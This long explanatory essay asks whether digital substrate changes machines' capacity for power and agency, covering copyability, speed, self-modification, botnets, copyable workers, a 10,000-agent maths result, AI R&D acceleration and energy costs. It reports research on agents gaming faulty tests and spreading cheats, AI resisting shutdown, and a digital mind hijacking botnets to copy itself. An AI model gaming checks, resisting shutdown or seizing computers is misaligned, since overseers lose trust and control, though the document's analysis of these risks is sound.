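# Whether machines differ from living things in their capacity to gain power and agency because of what they are made of

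## What does it mean to say that substrate matters for power and agency?

A substrate is the physical material and machinery in which a system's processes run, such as neurons for a human mind or silicon chips for a chatbot. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how much the substrate matters for having a mind. A newer debate, mostly among people who think about artificial intelligence (AI), is about whether the material of machines would make them develop aims, gather resources and keep control differently from living things.

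Writers who think substrate matters for power and agency give largely unrelated reasons. Some point out that anyone can copy a program, others that a computer has no use for clean air or farmland. Still others hold that nothing can want anything unless it is alive. Writers who disagree think that goals, organisation and ownership determine who gains power, and that material matters only by affecting those things, if at all. Because people who agree that substrate matters can disagree about nearly everything else, it helps to define the terms first.

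### Substrate, computation, agent, power

The same shopping list can have different substrates, such as paper or a phone. Either one will get the shopping done, but the paper still works when the phone's battery dies, and the phone can send its list across the world in a second. John Searle, a philosopher best known for denying that a program could be a mind, discussed a version of this contrast in The New York Review of Books, asking whether mentality is "like milk or like a song". Milk has to be made of a particular substance, whereas a song is the same song on a piano or a kazoo.

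A computation is a process that transforms states according to a rule. Adding up a restaurant bill is a computation, and either an abacus or a calculator can do it. *Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a "mechanistic" account on which a computing system manipulates things such as beads or voltages by rules that depend only on certain differences between them. An abacus therefore gives the same sum with wooden beads as with plastic ones. Some philosophers call computation medium-flexible because the same computation can run in gears or in transistors. The medium still needs enough distinct states, and the machinery must be able to organise, reach and change them.

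A rock in the morning sun shows why the condition is needed. As its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3, an observer could label the readings 0, 1, 0, 1 and claim that the rock is running a simple logic circuit. Stricter accounts of computation reject this claim because the sun causes the warming, and nothing in the rock's organisation makes the pattern hold. If the rock were at T in the evening, it might well not go on to T+1.

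An agent, in the minimal sense, is a system that selects actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A self-driving car, for example, picks lanes and turns to reach its destination. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a fairly demanding version of this sense, the "agentic planner", which uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's central example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco. Some self-driving cars and the game-playing program AlphaZero also qualify, but thermostats and forest fires do not, even though a fire brings about a certain outcome quite reliably.

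The strict sense adds that the aims must be the system's own. A passenger chose the car's destination, whereas nobody assigned a hungry fox its interest in rabbits. Searle had something like the strict sense in mind when he wrote in a review that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the review at length. Much of the disagreement about machine agency arises because one side uses the minimal sense and the other the strict one.

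Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through resources, allies and control over others. Money is a clear example because it helps both a person who wants to open a bakery and a person who wants to move abroad. Carlsmith's definition also emphasizes that power helps many different agents with many different objectives. But something can have large effects without agency. A pathogen can spread across a continent without any plan, which is why Carlsmith distinguishes pathogens and computer viruses from power-seeking agents.

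### One function in many materials

Multiple realizability is the idea that one kind of state or process can occur in physically different things. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Memory might one day run on an implanted chip. Substrate independence is the more general thesis that a mental or functional property can occur in many different materials if they are organised in the right way.

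Hilary Putnam introduced multiple realizability into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state, as water is H2O. If the theory were true, he argued, every creature capable of pain would have to share a single physical-chemical state, yet the candidates include humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses, whose nervous systems differ enormously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument two premises, that some mental kinds can occur in distinct physical kinds, and that a mental kind that can do so is not identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, so critics have to dispute a premise.

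David Lewis denied that pain must be the same physical state in every species if it is a physical state at all. The winning lottery number can be both 03 and 61 without contradiction, if one won this week and the other last week. In the same way, pain could be identical to one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. This is a good defence of the identity theory, but it does not bear on the question of power, because Lewis and Putnam can agree that humans and octopuses both have something that plays the role of pain.

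More recent critics doubt that real cases of different materials supporting the same function are as common as philosophers assumed. In one experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. Sceptics reply, as Polger reports, that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. The ferrets' poorer sight is the more important point for questions about power. Two materials can support the same function unequally well, and influence tends to go to whoever performs it better.

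Power and minimal agency are easy cases for multiple realizability. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor remarked in 1972 that ordinary functional things such as mousetraps can take many physical forms. The definition of power above mentions only what its holder can bring about, so a king or a corporation can have power, and nothing in the definition rules out a computer. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of mind. But substrate could still affect how much power something can gain, just as a wooden trap and a steel trap are both mousetraps, though one may catch many more mice.

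### The usual thesis is about consciousness

People who say "substrate independence" without explanation usually mean something about experience. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) stated the version that others now quote: mental states can arise in any of a broad class of physical substrates, and a system with the right computational structure and processes can have conscious experiences. Bostrom's argument needed only the weaker claim that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, say at the level of individual synapses, would also produce experience. On this view, neurotransmitters and other small molecules affect experience only through their effect on the computation.

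Twenty years later, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeated the 2003 wording and listed the thesis as true, though they put forward all the document's propositions tentatively. They also write that digital minds are so much easier to copy that they may need different rules on reproduction from biological minds that are otherwise their equals. Once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, they argue, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production. So two prominent defenders of substrate independence also think that substrate matters a lot for power, and the two views are compatible because the thesis is about who has experiences.

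Rejecting the thesis settles just as little. Searle rejected it and inferred that computers rising up to kill everyone was "not a real danger", because real malice requires consciousness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that the concern was "the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of an objective that humans had specified badly, not malice. Such a system would prefer to keep running and to acquire resources because both help with almost any task, an idea known as instrumental convergence. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes a thought experiment of Russell's. Suppose you have analysed a program and found that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious when it runs would not change your prediction.

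The thought experiment is persuasive within its limits, but it fixes the outcome in advance, so it cannot show that consciousness never affects what a system does. VanRullen holds that danger rises with intelligence and not with consciousness, but allows two exceptions. A conscious AI might feel empathy and so be safer. Or the algorithms that consciousness requires might also be necessary for very high intelligence, in which case a material that could not support consciousness could not support very high intelligence either. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, instead expects non-conscious AI to be safer. An AI with good grounds to believe itself non-conscious would have no selfish reason to resist shutdown, and humans would have no reason to grant it rights, which Hoel thinks would quickly lead them to lose control. Hoel concedes that such an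 AI might still resist for some greater good, and that deception and other alignment problems would remain.

In Hoel's mechanism, the AI's belief about its own consciousness changes its behaviour, and the beliefs of judges and voters change its legal position. A conscious machine that everyone believed to be unconscious would be in the same position as an unconscious one.

*Position* (2026), a paper on memory in language models, applies substrate independence to higher cognitive functions in general. This version of the thesis bears directly on power, because planning and memory help a system gain influence. The paper supports it with artificial agents and robots that run the wiring diagrams of a roundworm and a fruit fly and behave much as the animals do. This evidence is modest, because the worm has only about three hundred neurons and close resemblance in crawling doesn't show that the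 resemblance would hold for harder tasks.

### Four claims about substrate

Setting consciousness aside leaves four claims that writers make under the heading of substrate.

Saying that substrate matters can mean that digital hardware gives a system capabilities that brains lack. Signals travel faster in a computer than in a brain, skull size doesn't limit a computer's memory, and programs are easy to copy. This is an engineering claim that people can check by measurement.

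Saying that substrate matters can also mean that machines have different physical needs from living things. A data centre requires electricity and cooling, but not food or breathable air. This claim is about what machines would compete for and whether conditions that suit them would also suit animals and plants, not about how clever the machines are.

Another claim is that machines reproduce and evolve differently from organisms. Organisms pass on genes with small random changes, whereas people copy, edit and delete programs on purpose, and programs can sometimes copy themselves. Bostrom and Shulman worry that unregulated evolution would override the values of governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run.

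Finally, some philosophers and biologists hold that only living things have aims of their own, usually arguing that only living things must keep working to stay in existence. Measuring chips will not settle this claim, which concerns agency in the strict sense.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The claim about living things tends to reassure people, as it reassured Searle, while the claims about capabilities and needs tend to alarm them. Someone who believes all four could consistently think that machines will crowd out living creatures even though machines will never want anything.

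### Holding capabilities fixed

One test for sorting these claims is whether two systems made of different materials would still differ in power or agency if they had the same capabilities, including speed, ease of copying, goals and resources.

Suppose that Ana, a lawyer, exists both in her biological brain and as an emulation, a program that reproduces her brain's processing synapse by synapse. Bostrom estimated the computing power that such a hypothetical emulation would need. Scaling up from a well-understood piece of the retina gives about 10^14 operations per second for a whole brain. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10^16 to 10^17, or possibly more if the inner workings of synapses matter.

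Suppose everything except the substrate is held fixed. The emulation runs at the speed of Ana's brain, controls a body that moves as hers does, and has the same savings, friends and licence to practise. Nobody may copy it. It will then argue the same cases, strike the same bargains and gain whatever power Ana would have gained in its place. A follower of Searle may be right that the emulation has no aims of its own, but this would affect its power only if it sooner or later made the emulation behave differently from Ana, for instance by failing to see a long project through. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and experiments could provide evidence about it, but it amounts to denying that anyone could build the emulation as described.

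Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so if the emulation instead ran on a computer ten times as fast, emulated Ana would get ten days of thinking for each day that passes in the office. If copying were also allowed, one lawyer could become a firm of a thousand for the price of the hardware. Whether the copies would cooperate depends on what Ana wants. They would all share a goal such as abolishing a bad law, but if she wants to become a judge *herself*, they would be rivals. Bostrom and Shulman accordingly restrict their remark about identically motivated copies to AIs with "non-indexical" goals, meaning goals that do not refer to whoever holds them.

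The same properties can also reduce her power. A thief who takes the file has in effect kidnapped her. An enemy with a stolen copy can test manipulations on it until one works, then use that one on every other copy of her. Whoever owns the computer can pause her or rewrite her goals. Copyability creates power but doesn't determine who gets it, so an emulation with no legal rights might have less power than any other lawyer in the city, however many copies of her exist.

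The test can't show that substrate is unimportant, because it holds fixed speed and copyability, which are exactly what the digital substrate contributes. This guarantees the answer "no difference", much as steel and balsa wood would come out equal if one held strength and weight fixed. The test is used here to identify which properties make substrate matter. If the difference between the two Anas vanishes once speed and copying are equal, then speed and copying are the things to study and regulate, and it becomes sensible to ask whether some other material could have them.

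A substrate is decisive for power if no other material could supply what it supplies, but it can also matter through properties that other materials could share. Very few writers claim that a substrate is decisive, even among those who say most firmly that material matters, and carbon as such hardly figures in their arguments. Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) allows that a machine could think if it had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects substrate independence for consciousness, but it requires only that a system produce its own components from raw matter, a criterion it describes as neutral about substrate in principle. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) looks for the physical conditions of agency in a chamber of electrically charged dust, with no biological chemistry. *From cacophony to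 hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, treats theories on which material matters as constraints on what can carry out a function, which seems the right way to read them.

Other materials seem able to have the properties behind the other three claims as well. Copyability depends more on digital storage than on silicon, since an engineer could build a silicon device whose learned settings nobody can read out. And Carlsmith observes that the worry about creating agents much more intelligent than humans would apply in similar ways to new biological agents. But even if another material could have a property in principle, it may be a very long time before any does. Nobody can copy Ana's brain today, and a forecast for the next twenty years has to treat brains as uncopyable, whether or not copying them is possible in principle.

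## What can digital systems do that brains cannot?

Nobody can copy a brain, because it stores what it learns in cells that nobody can read out or duplicate. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Hinton, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind chatbots, thinks digital computers gain an enormous advantage in learning because their knowledge can outlive the hardware.

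A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, called weights. In a digital computer, each weight is a number in a file. Chip makers work hard, and their customers use a lot of energy, to make every chip process the file identically, so the file produces the same model on any of them. If every computer running a model were destroyed but one copy of its weights survived, engineers could build new computers and run the same model again.

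A designer can also give up this reliability by using analog components, which vary slightly in how much current they pass. A learning procedure can adjust each connection until the device works despite these variations, or by exploiting them, while using very little power. Hinton thinks of this as mimicking biology. The learned settings are then useless on any other chip, because each chip has different faults.

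The owner of an ageing analog computer can still save its knowledge by training a newer computer to imitate its outputs. Schools pass on knowledge in much the same way, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". A piano teacher can't hand over the connections in her brain that make her play well, so she can only demonstrate, correct her students and wait for them to improve.

### Three copies, three libraries

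Several copies of one digital model can read different things and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Suppose a model has only three weights, and three copies of it run on three computers. One copy reads medical textbooks, one reads case law and one reads recipes. The learning procedure calculates the small change to each copy's weights that would improve that copy's predictions about what it has just read.

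| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies at the start | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Change after medicine | +0.06 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Change after law | 0 | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| Change after recipes | +0.03 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Average change | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| All copies afterwards | 0.53 | −0.23 | 1.03 |

All three texts led to the same change to weight C, so it moves by the full amount. Only the law books led to a change to weight B, so it moves a third as far as the law copy alone would have moved it. After many such rounds, each copy has weights that suit all three libraries, though it has read only one of them.

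With the simplest learning procedure, in which each copy takes one small step from identical weights, the average is exactly the step that a single computer would have taken after reading all three texts. This works only with copies, because weight B might do a completely different job in a model that somebody trained separately, and averaging the two models would usually produce nonsense. Two people's brains differ in the same way, so people cannot combine what they learn by averaging their connections.

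In a lecture in Hobart, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton said that a sentence passes roughly 100 bits from one person to another, whereas two digital agents can share a billion bits, ten million times as much, by averaging their weights. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton's figure for copies with a trillion connections was "of the order of a trillion bits". The amount grows with the number of weights, so the first figure suits a small model and the second a very large one. The abstract of another Hinton talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, gives the advantage as "millions of times more efficient".

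These figures probably exaggerate the practical difference. "The bridge is out" contains few bits, but a driver may not need any others, whereas most of the bits in an exchange of weights record tiny adjustments that hardly matter individually. How much models end up knowing is a better guide. In Hobart, Hinton said that GPT-5 has only about 1% as many connections as a human brain yet knows thousands of times more. This seems right for breadth of facts. But the copies achieve it by reading vastly more than a person could, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as much language. Pooling is a huge advantage when there is plenty to read, but a smaller one when the relevant experience is scarce, as it would be for a program trying to work out how one particular head of state negotiates.

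### Sotala's list

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) gives a longer list. Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, was writing about hypothetical minds when no program could hold a decent conversation, so the list consists of predictions. It is a list about power, because it covers things that would help a digital mind achieve its goals, including allies and resources as well as intelligence.

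The simplest advantage is speed. A mind that thinks 10% faster than a person gains 36.5 days of thinking a year. Sotala concludes that such a mind would outcompete any mind with the same skills and resources. This is too strong for activities limited by something other than thinking, such as growing wheat, but it seems right for trading shares. It might even understate the advantage in designing computers, because faster researchers could build faster machines and then run on them, which would speed up their thinking again. Sotala expects this loop to continue until something else, such as the time needed to build a factory, limits it.

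Computers have lately gained more from extra processors than from faster ones, but the part of a job that processors cannot share limits the gain. Suppose a report takes nine hours of reading, which assistants could share, and one hour of writing, which only one person can do. Ten assistants finish the reading in 54 minutes, but the writing still takes an hour, so the job is 5.3 times as fast, not ten. Under Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, a job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast if n processors can share a fraction f of it.

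| Processors | Speed-up if they can share 50% of the job | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 99 |

If a tenth of a task can't be split among processors, the first 100 processors make the work about nine times as fast, and the next 9,900 add almost nothing. Thomas Kwa applied similar reasoning to AI companies in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. If coding used to take half of the staff's time and everything else is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double what they produce. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disagree with the assumptions.

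Sotala also gives the standard reply to Amdahl, from John Gustafson. People with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and the part that grows is usually the part the processors can share. A writer with 900 assistants could produce a report in two hours, spending one hour on writing and one on reading, during which the assistants would do 900 hours' worth of reading. A lone worker would need 901 hours to produce the same report. So having many processors may not help a mind answer much sooner, but it lets the mind consider far more before answering.

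The next advantage Sotala lists is self-modification. A digital mind with access to its own program could replace a slow algorithm with a better one from a new research paper. It could also try changes on thousands of copies of itself, keep the copies that improved and delete the rest. Better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and about 43,000 from algorithms. An employer could also save a copy of an emulated worker on a good morning, delete the tired version in the evening and start again from the saved one.

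A mind that edits its own motives might make itself believe that it has reached its goals when it hasn't, and then have no wish to undo the change. Researchers call this failure wireheading. Sotala also acknowledges that much of the list assumes minds that are easy to understand and modify. Today's language models don't fit that assumption, because their abilities come from billions of weights and nobody can reliably identify which ones to change to give a model a better sense of strategy. Developers mostly train new versions and test them, which is closer to the experiments on copies that Sotala describes than to a mind reading its own design documents.

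Copying has a more obvious benefit. A human worker takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala quotes a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to eighteen. A copy of a digital mind needs only the hardware to run it. Sotala estimated how much hardware a mind might get by breaking into other people's computers. At the time, Folding@home, a project that borrows volunteers' computers for research, reached about 10^15 operations per second with 290,000 machines, or 3.4 billion per machine. One study had found botnets, networks of hijacked computers, with as many as 350,000 members. A botnet of that size would supply 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second, or 1.2 × 10^17 once personal computers were a hundred times as powerful. A mind that needed 10^13 operations per second could then run 12,000 copies of itself on that botnet.

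Sotala calls this estimate relatively conservative, but it is very sensitive to its inputs. Another study that Sotala cites found that botnets rarely have an effective size of more than a few thousand machines, and 3,000 machines would support only about 100 copies. Sotala also quotes a later estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom, higher than Bostrom's from 2003, that emulating a human brain would most likely take 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. At that requirement, the whole botnet of 350,000 machines could not run even one emulation. Even in the favourable case, each copy would be spread over about 29 home computers and their internet connections, which would slow it down considerably.

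The remaining large advantage is cooperation. If a thousand farmers would all benefit from a flood barrier, each does best by letting the other 999 build it, so it may never get built. The economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people often fail in this way. Sotala suggests that copies with a shared goal and no self-interest would not free-ride, and so would not need the contracts and inspectors that firms use to try to prevent it. A copy might even accept deletion if others carried on the work. But copying a mind also copies its selfishness, so a thousand copies of a selfish person would be no better at building the barrier than the farmers.

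### Workers anyone can copy

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 and 2008 that copyable workers would come to dominate large parts of the economy, as Sotala reports. Suppose the hardware to run a digital accountant costs $2 an hour and firms pay accountants $40. Anyone who runs an extra copy makes $38 an hour, so people run more copies. As the supply of accountants grows, the wage falls, and copying stays profitable until the wage is about $2. Most digital minds could refuse to work for so little without changing the result, because copies of a single willing one can fill every vacancy. Human accountants can't live on $2 an hour, so they leave the trade.

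The same would happen in any trade that a copyable mind could learn. Hanson imagined billions of digital minds living at "insectlike urban densities" and paying rents that most humans could not afford. Each copy would be poor, but together they would control a lot of wealth. Sotala adds that their power would depend on whether they could cooperate. It would also depend on whether they were allowed to own anything. If a company owned the accountants, they would have no wealth to pool, and the gains would go to the company and its customers.

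Hanson's argument assumes competing suppliers and plentiful hardware. A company with the only good accountant program could charge $39, keep most human accountants out of work and become very rich. While chips are scarce, running another accountant may mean running one fewer drug researcher, and people can keep the jobs where machines have the smallest advantage. Governments could also tax or forbid copying, and some customers will go on paying for a human nurse or barman. The argument is therefore strongest for work done entirely on a computer, when there are several rival suppliers and chips are cheap. A lot of well-paid work fits that description, and it is hard to see what would keep its wages up.

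### Ten thousand agents and one equation

Some of these advantages have now been observed. In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that its agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can break down, so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also gives the number of agents as 10,000.

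OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff divided AI agents into groups that could communicate internally, asking some groups for a proof and others for a disproof. Staff also posed easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled it in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and found the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have done about a century of continuous labour in under four days.

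The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on this problem. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so each agent mostly worked alone and reported to the others only occasionally. The account describes the sharing as messages and summaries, so the agents were using language, which Hinton considers the slow way to share knowledge. Hinton's fast way had its effect earlier, in training, and again partway through the work, when a further trained version of the model became ready and OpenAI switched its agents to it, which no university could do with its mathematicians.

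Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents used on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for ninety years, would cost about $6.5 million. That is $650 for each of the 10,000 agents, or around $7 per agent per hour over 88 hours. The real cost may be quite different, because OpenAI used a more capable model that it does not sell.

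It is unclear how much of the result was due to the number of agents. OpenAI does not compare the large group with 100 agents on the same problem, or with 10,000 copies of a weaker model. Human guidance also mattered, because staff chose the problems, the versions and when to shift resources. Some mathematicians suspect that the guidance went further. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from their work, and whether private Codex material had played a part. OpenAI replied that it began after hearing a rumour and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release.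 It could not rule out, however, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Either way, the result shows that copying lets a company put 10,000 agents on one question within days, although the agents did not choose the question themselves.

### Machines that speed up their own development

There is also some evidence that AI can speed up its own development, though it concerns a company improving its products rather than a mind rewriting itself. After about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure might be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno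 a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment as finding that, on one index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models served mainly as research assistants, and METR understood that they could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of the work.

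Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, people with access to the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, and Amdahl's law shows how staff could be sincere even if the company is only twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole goes about twice as fast. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

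There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate too. The benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a computer can check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would like. But METR had access that no other outsider had, and a range that starts at 1.3 still means that AI is probably speeding up AI research to some extent. Neuroscientists use their brains to study brains, but this has not let them produce a new version of the brain every few months, as AI developers do with their models.

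### What similarity costs

Having 10,000 colleagues who think alike is not always helpful. A manipulation that works on one copy of emulated Ana, for instance, works on all of them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied a less dramatic weakness, whether AI agents that work together pick up cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent.

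Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

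Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected reduced cheating but didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. The reviewer and the workers were the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, which almost always recognised the cheat as a reviewer but copied it a third of the time when it had to get code past a test.

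In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and none of the code carried a label. The share of cheats on the first problem grew from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, against 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12%. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled one.

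Vaid did not vary how alike the agents were, so the experiments do not directly test the effect of similarity. People also break rules more when they see others get away with it, and Vaid cites research on this in explaining the results. But the differences between models suggest that similarity carries a risk. Shown one accepted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team of only gpt-5.6-luna would be nearly certain to go wrong, while a team of only Claude Opus 5.5 might well never do so. A mixed team would presumably fall in between and contain some members who object. Copying therefore makes the original's dispositions matter more, whether they are good or bad. The models may also rank differently on other tasks, since Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats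 far more readily than an OpenAI one.

The effect did not last long in these experiments. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The models had fixed weights, so whatever they learned from teammates disappeared with the conversation. A system that averaged weight changes from its copies' daily work would not lose what they learned so easily, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that entered training data would do lasting harm.

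### Silicon or digital?

Speed depends on the material. A computer made of brass gears, like the one Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s, would be digital, and an engineer could copy its settings exactly and average them with those of another, but it would take an extremely long time to answer a question. Digital minds are fast because they use electronic signals. Silicon is the best-developed material for handling those signals, but the argument for speed doesn't depend on silicon in particular.

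Copying and averaging depend on digital storage, which a silicon chip need not have. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes a learning procedure that might suit analog and neuromorphic chips (the latter built to work somewhat like nerve cells), but acknowledges that users could no longer naturally copy such a system to millions of devices. Living things also store information digitally. DNA is a string of four letters that cells copy with very few mistakes. But animals do not write what they learn into their genes, so a mouse cannot pass on its knowledge of the maze this way.

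Self-modification and cooperation depend much less on the medium. To improve itself, a mind needs access to its own workings and some understanding of them, and having its weights in a file gives it only the access. To cooperate, copies need goals that don't set them against each other. Sotala's botnet and Hanson's accountants also need many compatible computers that somebody can rent or steal. The industry that makes those computers might change direction. If electricity became expensive enough for companies to prefer analog chips, they would save power but lose both the exact copies and the averaging.

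## What does computation cost in energy and materials?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large computing cluster draws about 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much. Part of the difference comes from exact copying, which requires a machine to ignore small variations in its own material, so it can't make use of them. Some writers think exact copying takes so much energy that digital machines will never do what brains do. If they are right, energy might limit how much influence machines can gain, but only if it limits the abilities that bring influence.

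### Signalling with an arm

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), imagines a person who signals by moving a forearm. In a digital code the arm is either up or down, so each signal carries one bit. In an analog code the angle matters too, and if a friend across a field can tell sixteen angles apart, each signal carries four bits. But the friend will misread the analog code more often, and a lamp that only switches on and off can't send it.

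According to Chirimuuta, brains exploit the physical properties of their material, as the analog code exploits those of the arm. Neurons send voltage spikes, but most of the brain's signalling consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy and depend on the shapes of particular molecules. Computer designers instead try to keep the material's physical details from affecting the computation. They count only two ranges of voltage, as 0 and 1, and the owner pays for fans to keep heat from pushing a voltage out of its range.

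Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it accounts for all of its known abilities and people could implement that description in a fundamentally different material, using resources they can reasonably expect to have. A laptop qualifies because engineers could build a somewhat less efficient one from other chemical components. An artificial neural network that describes a brain can feasibly be implemented, but it leaves out the brain's chemistry and so doesn't account for all of the brain's known abilities. A description of every molecule might account for them, but running it would take more resources than people can reasonably expect to have.

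The argument that brains are medium dependent starts from their energy use. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection favoured brains that did more signalling with less energy. The signals that need the least energy use whatever properties the cells already have, whereas a description that works in any material has to ignore most of those properties. A brain that fit such a description would therefore leave many of its cells' properties unused, and brains that needed less energy would have replaced it. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible.

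The word "human-like" narrows this conclusion. Chirimuuta means a machine that has all the human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. Neural networks may still have what Chirimuuta calls "an alien form of information processing" that people might want to call intelligence.

Other philosophers reject even the narrow version. Zoe Drayson, as Chirimuuta reports, replies that neurons' properties affect how they compute, but the computation doesn't depend on those properties. This seems right in principle, but it doesn't help an engineer if the only alternative to neurons is a data centre the size of Asia. Gualtiero Piccinini points to artificial networks that model the visual system well, and Chirimuuta answers that these networks reproduce only some of the visual system's abilities.

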